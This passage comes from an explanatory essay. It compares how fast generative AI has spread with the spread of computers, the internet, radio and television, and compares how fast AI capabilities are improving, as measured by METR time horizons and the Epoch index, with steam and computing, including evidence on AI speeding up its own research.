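Here *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. The level of use in a country affects *a*, while *b* and *c* describe the common shape of the curve. The last term rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens.

Suppose *c* is one and the technology was invented in 1900. In a country with a lag of 10 years, the technology has been present for 50 years by 1960, and the last term makes use grow by about 2 percent a year. In a country with a lag of 50 years, it has been present for only 10 years, and the term adds about 10 percent a year. A country with a steep curve therefore probably got telephones recently, while one with few telephones but a flat curve probably got them early and never used them much.

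*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization, later extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and estimates the average lag at 41 years. The last column gives the range after excluding the tenth of countries with the shortest lags and the tenth with the longest.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Range for most countries |
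|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 | 35 to 171 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 17 to 122 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 1 to 92 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 to 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 to 66 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 to 65 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 to 4 |

A negative lag is impossible, so it shows how rough the estimates are. Fink and colleagues discarded estimates that were too imprecise or that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, which left only 57 percent. The lag also depends on the invention date used. Fink and colleagues date solar power to the first silicon cell, when it was far too expensive for most uses.

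Even so, the lags have become shorter. The lag is about 1.1 percent shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, so it halves over about 62 years. It halves over 57 years in developing countries but 102 in advanced economies, so much of the worldwide improvement comes from poorer countries catching up.

Lags seem to have shortened even faster for inventions after 1990, by 5.7 percent a year. But this result depends on only three successive generations of mobile network, 2G, 3G and 4G. The data also end in 2023, so a country that needed 20 years to get 4G could not yet appear in them.

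### Earlier arrival, unequal use

A country can adopt a technology early and still use it little. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) measures adoption and intensity of use separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Over the past two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed in how long they take to adopt new technologies but widened in how intensively they use them. In the paper's model, these two changes account for about 80 percent of the growth in the income gap between those countries since 1820.

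Fink and colleagues also find that the intensity gap widened, at least for inventions before 1990. Developing countries use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones (44 to 53 percent, depending on the calculation). Mobile networks seem to be an exception, with 4G apparently at 135 percent of the advanced-economy level. But the mobile network figures count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they have a phone, so they are weak evidence of use.

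*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that technologies do not spread along an S-shaped (logistic) curve when the measure includes how intensively people use them. The share of homes with electricity cannot exceed 100%, for example, but people can keep buying appliances after every home has a connection.

### Has reorganisation become faster?

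An adoption lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, but much of the delay that David described comes afterwards, so shorter adoption lags do not answer this question. American manufacturers had electric motors almost as soon as anyone did, but waited nearly four decades for output per hour to surge.

The wait for results was clearly shorter for electricity than for steam, but whether it has shortened since depends on the starting dates. Steam made its peak contribution 81 to 101 years after Watt's patent. For electricity, the wait was 37 years from Edison's power station to the surge of the 1920s. For computers, it was 24 years from the microprocessor of 1971 to the surge that began in 1995. But firms and governments were using computers long before the microprocessor, and counting from the first commercial computers of 1951 makes the wait 44 years, longer than for electricity. Counting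 electricity from the Niagara line of 1896 makes its wait 23 years, about the same as the wait for computers after the microprocessor.

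## Have language models spread faster than computers and the internet?

Language models have spread faster than the personal computer did, both at work and when use at home is included, from any of the starting dates described earlier. Whether they have spread faster than the internet depends on the starting date. The best evidence comes from the United States, where the Census Bureau began asking people in 1984 whether they used a computer. Forty years later, three economists asked Americans almost the same questions about generative AI.

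### A survey that copies an older one

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, modelled their survey on the Current Population Survey, the large monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. The October 1984 edition included questions about whether employed people directly used a computer for their job and about computer use at home. Bick and colleagues asked these questions about generative AI instead of computers and added others about days and minutes of use. After a pilot in June 2024, they collected 5,014 responses in August and 5,329 in November from adults aged 18 to 64.

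The respondents belonged to a commercial online panel of about 15 million people, which is not a random sample of Americans. The survey company therefore invited a mix of people that matched the population in age, education, income and other respects. It also dropped anyone who finished in less than half the typical time. The researchers then weighted the answers to correct the remaining differences. People aged 18 to 24, for example, made up 15 percent of the population but 12 percent of the sample, so their answers needed more weight.

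People who answer online surveys may also be keener on new technology than other people, and weighting can't correct for this. Two checks suggest it did not distort the results much. A separate online panel gave very similar figures in December 2024, and the results agree with surveys of ChatGPT use that included people without internet access.

The economists now update their results every quarter. The table combines three of their series from 2026: *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, *Adoption Rate for Work* and *Adoption Rate Outside of Work*. The work figures are shares of employed adults, and the others are shares of all adults aged 18 to 64.

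| Quarter | Any use | Use for work | Use outside work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, third | 44.6% | 33.3% | |
| 2024, fourth | 46.3% | 31.0% | |
| 2025, first | 48.0% | 32.7% | |
| 2025, second | 51.9% | 35.1% | 45.9% |
| 2025, third | 54.5% | 37.4% | 48.6% |
| 2025, fourth | 55.9% | 40.7% | 49.7% |
| 2026, first | 57.9% | 43.4% | 51.3% |
| 2026, second | 61.8% | 45.2% | 54.8% |

The dip in work use in late 2024 is about as large as chance alone could produce between two samples of this size, and revisions to the estimates matter more. The economists first announced their results in the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), which put the share of people using generative AI for any purpose in August 2024 at 39.4 percent. The current series gives 44.6 percent for the same round, and the difference equals more than half a year of growth. The version published in *Management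 Science* in 2026 under the same title gives 45 percent for late 2024.

Since the survey began, the share of adults who use generative AI at all has grown by about ten percentage points a year. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, that pace corresponds to a steepness *r* of about 0.4, which means eleven years to climb from 10 to 90 percent. Extended backwards, the same curve implies that 29 percent of adults were already using generative AI in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and a ceiling of 80 percent still gives 26 percent. In fact, hardly anyone used it then, so adoption must have been much faster in the first two years than it has been since.

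### Counting from ChatGPT

Bick and colleagues measure each technology's spread from its first mass-market product. They use the IBM PC of August 1981 for the personal computer and ChatGPT for AI. For the internet, they use April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation closed its own network and commercial traffic took over. Measured this way, AI reached 39 percent of adults in under two years, while the internet took about five years to reach a similar share and the personal computer about twelve.

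At work, AI had a smaller lead at first. In the working paper, 27 percent of workers used AI for their jobs in 2024, two years after ChatGPT, and 25 percent used a computer in 1984, three years after the IBM PC. The researchers concluded that AI had spread at work "as fast as" the personal computer, which they changed to "faster" in the published version. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* still describes AI as spreading as rapidly as personal computers did, but later survey rounds favour "faster". Use of AI at work reached 45 percent three and a half years after ChatGPT, whereas use of computers reached 37 percent eight years after the IBM PC.

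Younger, better-educated and better-paid people took up both computers and AI sooner, but the gender pattern differed. Women led in computer use at work because many secretaries and administrative assistants got computers early, whereas men lead in AI use.

### Counting from GPT-2

Esposito and Zhang instead count from the first usable product, which adds almost four years to the period for AI and leaves the period for the internet unchanged. The table shows both counts, using the revised series for AI.

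| Use | Date | Years from first mass-market product | Years from first usable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers at work, 25% | 1984 | 3 | 7 |
| Computers at work, 37% | 1989 | 8 | 12 |
| Internet at work, 26% | 2000 | 5 | 5 |
| Internet at work, 42% | 2001 | 6 | 6 |
| AI at work, 33% | August 2024 | under 2 | 5½ |
| AI at work, 45% | May 2026 | 3½ | 7 |
| Computers, any use by adults, about 40% | 1993 | 12 | 16 |
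| Computers, owned by households, about 40% | 1999 | 18 | 22 |
| Internet, households with access, about 40% | 2000 | 5 | 5 |
| AI, any use by adults, 45% | August 2024 | under 2 | 5½ |

AI spread well over twice as fast as the internet when measured from the release of ChatGPT. If the count starts at GPT-2 instead, the two had spread about equally by year five, both at home and at work. AI is far ahead of the personal computer from either starting point.

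AI and the internet may not have spread equally fast, because Esposito and Zhang count AI from GPT-2, a research tool, but count the internet from 1995, when it was long past that stage. The World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991, and the first widely used browser, Mosaic, appeared in 1993. The internet reached two-fifths of households nine years after the first of those dates and seven years after the second, so AI is ahead again by either count.

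The survey also began too late to show when AI use reached 40 percent. Use was already at 45 percent in the first full round, so the times in the table for AI are upper limits. AI adoption may since have moved ahead of internet adoption at the same stage. By year seven, counting from GPT-2, 62 percent of adults were using AI. Census figures put internet access at about half of American households in 2001 and 55 percent in 2003, six and eight years after 1995.

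However, these comparisons mix adults with households. A connected household can include adults who never go online, and people without a connection at home may use one at work. By 1993 about two-fifths of adults used a personal computer somewhere, but household ownership did not reach that level until about 1999. Changing the measure moves the date by six years, more than the four years between the home computers of 1977 and the IBM PC.

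Part of the 16-point rise in internet use at work between 2000 and 2001 probably comes from a difference between the two surveys. Small leads in either direction are therefore weak evidence that one technology spread faster than another.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls AI's speed of adoption "unprecedented". Its comparison with computers and the internet relies on Bick and colleagues, so it counts AI adoption from the release of ChatGPT. Its evidence on electricity is the long lag before farm households got it, which doesn't show how long electricity took to reach the first two-fifths of homes. The closest equivalent to that lag for AI would be the gap in adoption between rich and poor countries, which is still wide.

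### How long does it take to reach 50 million users?

A popular list ranks technologies by how long they took to reach 50 million users. The US Department of Commerce helped spread it in 1998 with *The Emerging Digital Economy*, which gave radio 38 years, the personal computer 16, television 13 and the internet four. Another version, by the website Visual Capitalist, gives television 22 years and the internet seven, and ends with the mobile game Pokémon Go at 19 days. Writers now often add ChatGPT, because analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users about two months after its launch.

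Gisle Hannemyr, a researcher at the University of Oslo, criticised the figures for radio and television in *The Internet as Hyperbole* (2003) and disputed the claim that the internet had spread at an unmatched rate. The radio figure of 38 years fits the time from 1922 to 1960, by which point about 50 million American homes had a radio, whereas the internet figure counts people. The 1930 census found radios in about 12 million homes. With roughly four people in each, nearly 50 million Americans could already listen ten years after regular broadcasting began.

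The claim that television took 13 years to reach 50 million people is defensible if the count starts with the first regular American broadcasts in 1939. By 1952, about 15 million homes had a television, or roughly 50 million people. But the Second World War stopped the production of sets for several of those years, and 1952 was only six years after sales resumed.

A fixed number of users is also a different share of the population in different periods. Fifty million people were about 40 percent of Americans in 1930 and less than 20 percent in the late 1990s. Radio took about ten years to reach two-fifths of American homes, and the internet took about five. By that measure the internet spread perhaps twice as fast as radio, compared with more than nine times as fast by the figures in the list.

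Measured by share of homes, television spread at a pace comparable to that of the internet and AI. About 9 percent of American homes had a set in 1950 and almost 65 percent in 1955, a gain of 11 points a year, even though a set was a major purchase. AI use has grown by about ten points a year since 2024, close to television's pace in the early 1950s. AI has still spread faster over its whole history if the count starts with ChatGPT.

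Worldwide totals make ChatGPT look faster still. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, more than 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. The internet reached 800 million users in about 2003, eight years after it opened commercially, though the world's population in 2003 was about a fifth smaller than it is now. ChatGPT spread faster partly because it is a service that runs on the internet. Another such service, Meta's social network Threads, gained 100 million sign-ups in five days in July 2023, far faster than ChatGPT. The speed at which a service gains users reflects how easy it is to join and is a poor guide to how much will change as a result.

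### Why could people start so quickly?

Computers were expensive in the early 1980s, and getting online in 1995 required a computer, a modem and a contract with a service provider. The basic version of ChatGPT was free and ran on devices that people already had. In the Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, Deming calls computers and the internet "base layers" that were already in place, and suggests that we could think of generative AI as an addition to the internet.

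ChatGPT also took little skill to use because people write or speak to it in ordinary language, whereas early computers often required them to learn commands. *Generative AI in Higher Education* adds that AI combines tools that students previously had to find separately, such as grammar checkers, homework sites and video tutorials. Newcomers can therefore see its uses at once.

This explanation makes the record of fast adoption less surprising and limits what we can infer from it. If the transition includes the decades spent buying computers and connecting homes to the internet, AI's spread is only its last and cheapest step. But fast adoption still gives people less time to adjust to AI, even if earlier investment made it possible.

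### Many users, few hours

Surveys of "any use" count a person who asked one question last month the same as a person who uses AI all day. At Middlebury College in Vermont, 82.5 percent of students used generative AI for their studies, but only 10.6 percent used it daily or almost daily, and another 26.2 percent used it a few times a week. More than half of the users used it a few times a month or less.

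A Gallup poll of 23,717 US employees in February 2026 found that half used AI at work. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* explains that this half includes anyone who used it in some form over a year. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports that 28 percent used it at least a few times a week and 13 percent daily.

In Bick and colleagues' revised results for late 2024, 27 percent of employed adults had used AI for work in the previous week, 10 percent on every workday and 17 percent on some. According to the working paper, on days when workers used AI, 21 percent used it for less than 15 minutes, 47 percent for 15 to 59 minutes, and 32 percent for an hour or more.

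The researchers used such answers to estimate what share of all American working hours involved AI. Their first estimate was 0.5 to 3.5 percent, the working paper of February 2025 raised it to 1 to 5 percent, and the published version gives 1 to 7 percent. Even the top of that range is far below the share of people who use AI. If 27 percent of workers used AI for two hours of a 40-hour week, it would be involved in 5 percent of their working hours but less than 1.4 percent of all working hours.

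The old computer survey has a similar weakness, because it asked whether people used a computer at work but not for how many hours. The wording of the question matches across the four decades, but people who answered "yes" may have meant different amounts of use. An employer who bought an expensive computer in 1984 probably expected someone to use it regularly, whereas an employee can try a free chatbot once. If early computer users did use the technology more, counting users exaggerates AI's lead.

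A newer survey by the same team measures how far AI has reached into particular jobs. The researchers showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they performed and which ones AI regularly helped with. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) summarises the result as "widespread" but "shallow":

| Share of workers using AI | Occupations that reach it | Tasks that reach it |
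|---|---|---|
| At least 20% | more than 80% | more than 40% |
| At least 50% | 40% | fewer than 3% |
| More than 70% | 16% | none |

AI use ranges from 87 percent among computer and information research scientists to 5 percent among animal caretakers. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, workers use it for different parts of the job. Those who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. The researchers think this is because people learn from experience, so they expect workers to use AI for more tasks over time. However, the same pattern could arise if the most enthusiastic workers started first.

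### Why do surveys of firms give much lower figures?

Until October 2025, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and the share jumped to 17 percent. By October 2026 it had reached 24 percent.

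Changing the question therefore added about seven points in a month, more than the previous two years of growth. A graph that joined the two series would show a surge in late 2025 that came mostly from the new question. The growth within each series is real. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Jeffrey Allen, 2026) finds that the share under the old question rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025.

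Allen compares surveys of firms with surveys of workers for the end of 2025. About 18 percent of firms used AI, but about 41 percent of workers did. One reason for the gap is that a survey of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a large company. If nine firms have five employees each, a tenth has 55, and only the tenth adopts AI, then 10 percent of firms use it, but as many as 55 percent of workers might.

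The other reason is that many employees use AI without their employer having decided to adopt it. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, who runs the online storage company Box, on an earlier example from the early 2010s, when office workers frustrated with their employer's software signed up for Box on their own and brought it into their companies. A worker who drafts emails with a free chatbot appears in the survey of workers, but possibly not in the survey of firms.

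Esposito and Zhang compare the 24 percent of firms in 2026 with the 25 percent of workers who used computers in 1984, but firms and workers are again mismatched groups. The firm figures are more useful for showing how many businesses have made AI part of their operations, and by that measure most have not.

### Large differences between countries

American figures are a poor guide to AI use in the rest of the world. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

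The 2026 AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University, puts regular use of generative AI at 61 percent in Singapore, 54 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 28.3 percent in the United States, which ranks 24th. These figures come second-hand from a blogger, Pudgy Cat, in *AI Spread Faster Than the Internet, But America Barely Uses It*. The American figure is less than half of what Bick and colleagues find, probably in part because they count any use, not just "regular" use. The ranking also fits poorly with survey results from the St. Louis Fed, which show that 43 percent of American workers use AI for their jobs, compared with an average of 32 percent in the European countries surveyed. Country rankings seem to depend heavily on who is surveyed and what counts as use.

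Appel and colleagues look at where people use Anthropic's model, Claude, rather than relying on surveys. They divide each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of one means average use per working-age person. Israel scores 7 and Singapore about 4.6, while India scores 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Use per working-age person is therefore about 35 times as high in Israel as in Nigeria. The index covers only Claude, which may be unusually popular in some countries. Still, richer countries generally use it more, as economists found with earlier technologies.

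Language is one possible barrier. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the speakers of every language that had at least one conversational model openly available on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They then fitted a Gompertz curve to the total for 2020 to 2024:

speakers covered at time *t* = *A* × e^(−*b* × e^(−*ct*))

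Here *A* is the ceiling, *b* sets how late the rise comes, and *c* sets how steep it is. The curve is S-shaped like the logistic curve, but it is steepest at about 37 percent of the ceiling instead of half. Language models had a lower *b* (0.927) and a higher *c* (1.31) than mobile phones, personal computers, broadband and electric cars. The researchers describe this as "hyper-growth", without the slow start of earlier technologies.

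The fitted curves are weak evidence that people adopted language models faster, because they measure how many people could find a model in their language, whether or not they used it. When developers release one model that covers a hundred languages, all speakers of those languages join the total on the same day, whereas mobile phones and computers had to reach their users one at a time. Someone who speaks two covered languages is also counted twice.

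The researchers also rescaled time so that technologies with records of different lengths fit on the same graph. This lets them compare the shapes of the curves but removes most of the information about speed in years. A technology with 40 years of data could have the same *c* as one with five years of data but have grown at about one-eighth the speed. Five yearly observations are also very few for estimating three unknown numbers.

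The study's evidence on inequality is stronger because it does not depend on the fitted curves. English gained up to 50,000 new models in a year, while the languages at the bottom of the list gained about four each. Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers, had ten models in all. This count overstates the exclusion of its speakers, because many also know English and can use English models, but people who speak only a poorly served language do not have that option.

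## How fast are the models themselves improving?

The length of the software tasks that AI models can complete has doubled about every four and a half months since early 2023. Steam engines took decades to double their fuel efficiency, though the two measures are hard to compare. The tests behind the most quoted figures are also now too easy to measure the newest models reliably.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

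The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A task time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the researchers find it:

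1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead.
2. An AI model with access to software tools attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

We can write the curve as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the 50 percent horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is one, a model with a horizon of 16 hours succeeds at 94 percent of one-hour tasks, 80 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 64-hour tasks.

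The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can complete, not how long it can keep working, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people. A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for two days. METR's tasks come with full instructions, and the people it times are new to the project. Someone who already knew the code might need far less time.

The table combines METR's results with figures from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information about METR's newest tests.

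| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Released November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released September 2026 | about a working week |

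If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled a little over nine times in the 42 months between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period and the tasks. METR's original paper found about seven months for 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January with a larger set of tasks, and got 89 days for models released since 2024. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November 2026 update. In a three-year forecast, the horizon would grow about 35-fold at the seven-month rate, 5,000-fold at the 89-day rate and 1,000-fold at the 3.6-month rate.

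The longest time horizons are unreliable because a test can only measure a model's horizon if some of the tasks are too hard for that model. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so its true horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, when the test had been in use for 14 months, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that no value above 16 hours was reliable.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's replacement task set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new set includes far longer tasks and some that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical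 arguments.

Critics had raised this problem before. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's original tasks are scored automatically, rarely penalize mistakes and never require working with others. Witkin also thinks METR timed too few people and drew them from too narrow a group. Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that a 50 percent success rate shows nothing about reliability, and that the old test could still measure progress at 80 or 95 percent. At an 80 percent success rate, Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was about four hours.

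These objections weaken claims about what a model with a given horizon can do at work. They weaken the trend less, because the 80 percent horizon on METR's tasks has grown at a similar rate. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

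### The Epoch index and a mathematics test

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates both the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Epoch estimates the pace of improvement since late 2024 at 14 points a year, while the pace on OpenAI's own version of the index has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

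A steady rise in points and a horizon that keeps doubling can describe the same progress, though the steady rise may look slower. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. At 14 points a year, that means a doubling every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps in the way a thermometer does. Whether AI progress is "exponential" therefore depends on the measure used.

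Epoch has also found that progress sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics. AI companies have concentrated on these subjects, where computers can check the answers, so other abilities may not have improved as quickly.

One mathematics test stayed useful for about as long as METR's first set of tasks. In July 2025 Epoch released the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark, with 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a later version with 43 problems, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The model later solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had revised the problems after finding errors in 42 percent of the whole benchmark.

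### How fast did steam engines and computers improve?

Based on the coal figures given earlier, British steam engines doubled in efficiency about every 40 to 50 years, depending on the starting date.

Pumping engines in Cornwall improved faster. In 1811, Cornish mine managers began publishing monthly reports of each engine's "duty", the weight of water it could raise by one foot for each bushel of coal. Average duty rose from about 20 million pounds in 1815 to nearly 50 million in the late 1830s, so it doubled in a little under 20 years. The economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari, who has studied the reports, attributes much of the improvement to openness. Engineers mostly did without patents and could see at once which designs worked, whereas Watt's patent had discouraged improvements until it expired in 1800.

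Computing improved much faster than either. The economist William Nordhaus calculated in 2001 that the computing power a dollar could buy had grown by 55 percent a year since 1940, doubling every 19 months. In the century before the Second World War, it had grown perhaps tenfold, doubling about every 30 years.

To compare AI on the same measure, we need its efficiency. One narrow example is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in 82 documented steps. This is a 33-fold gain, or five doublings in about two years. The volunteers publish each step, as the Cornish engineers did, but they work on one small, unchanging task, and some of their methods may not help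 with larger models.

| Technology | What doubled | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| British steam engines in general | Work per pound of coal | 40 to 50 years |
| Cornish pumping engines, 1815 to late 1830s | Work per bushel of coal | under 20 years |
| Computing, 1940 to 2001 | Computing power per dollar | 19 months |
| NanoGPT speedrun, 2024 to 2026 | Training speed on fixed hardware | about 5 months |
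| AI models, 2023 to 2026 | Length of task | about 4½ months |

The last row shouldn't be compared with the others on the same scale. A mine owner whose engine became twice as efficient could pump the same water with half the coal, but the older engine could still do the job if he bought more coal. A model whose horizon is too short for a task often fails at it however much its user spends.

A doubled horizon doesn't double useful work either. The gain depends on how many tasks lie between the old horizon and the new one, and on how much time people spend checking for failures. Going from 30 seconds to a minute probably changed very few jobs, but going from four hours to eight could change many more.

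### Could AI speed up its own development?

Steam engines and computers helped engineers build better steam engines and computers, but people still had to think of the improvements. The main argument for treating AI differently is that it may take over part of that thinking. If a model can write code and run experiments, the next model arrives sooner and can do more of the research, so the one after it arrives sooner still. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that each round leaves less time to check a model before it helps build its successor.

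Whether the loop grows or dies out depends first on the returns to research. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and the number of computer chips stays the same. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the research effort from those chips. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

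If the first doubling takes 12 months and *r* is two, the next two take 8.5 and 6 months, and progress speeds up without any new chips. If *r* is one, every doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is one half, because good ideas become harder to find, the next two take 24 and 48 months, and progress slows. The threshold at *r* = 1 is the same kind that separates explosive from ordinary growth in the long-run models described earlier. Nobody knows *r* precisely for AI research, and published estimates fall on both sides of one.

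Limited computing power and slow experiments can also hold the loop back. Suppose that half the time in a research project goes into writing code and analysing results, and half into waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding and analysis 12 times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.85 times as fast. Even if the coding and analysis took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. More chips or smaller experiments could shorten the wait, but building chip factories and power stations takes years. Companies can also interrupt the loop deliberately, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused some of their training in 2026.

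William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade or less. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that the total thinking AI can do has been growing more than 500 times as fast, because of more chips, better software and larger models. Once AI matched human researchers in ability, it would therefore soon provide most of the world's research effort.

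At 4 percent a year, research effort grows about 50-fold in a century. To grow that much in a decade, it would have to increase by 48 percent a year, far less than MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure for AI. So their estimate could hold even if AI's growth slowed a lot. A bigger threat to it is that extra thinking may be a poor substitute for trials that take a fixed time, such as growing a crop or following patients for five years. They consider such limits but still think a century of progress in a decade is plausible.

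### What has happened inside AI companies?

In 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research Claude, its model, "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company also plans to have stronger safeguards in place when progress reaches a threshold of two years' worth in a single year. In its August risk report, it said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

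In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities, so the claim does not mean that AI is improving itself without human involvement. Cunningham and colleagues also judged that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough.

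METR's report of 5 November gave the strongest evidence of acceleration so far. Its researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

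METR concluded that Anthropic's public August report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Rodriguez reports that METR got a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. Rodriguez also reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market launch, that it has crossed its threshold, a claim based partly on what the company expects from its next models.

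Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, describes how Anthropic removed from a report of about 100 pages most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Cornwall's experience with its engines suggests that he may be right about the details helping other companies.

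The published evidence of acceleration has other possible explanations. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR itself notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

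Employees' estimates are much higher. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Speeding up one person's work may not speed up the whole company, and a gain of 12 times on half of the work could mean research goes only about twice as fast. In a separate survey of AI use, METR (2026) found that people estimated AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated their gains.

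OpenAI has published more about ordinary work than Anthropic has. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, complete research tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

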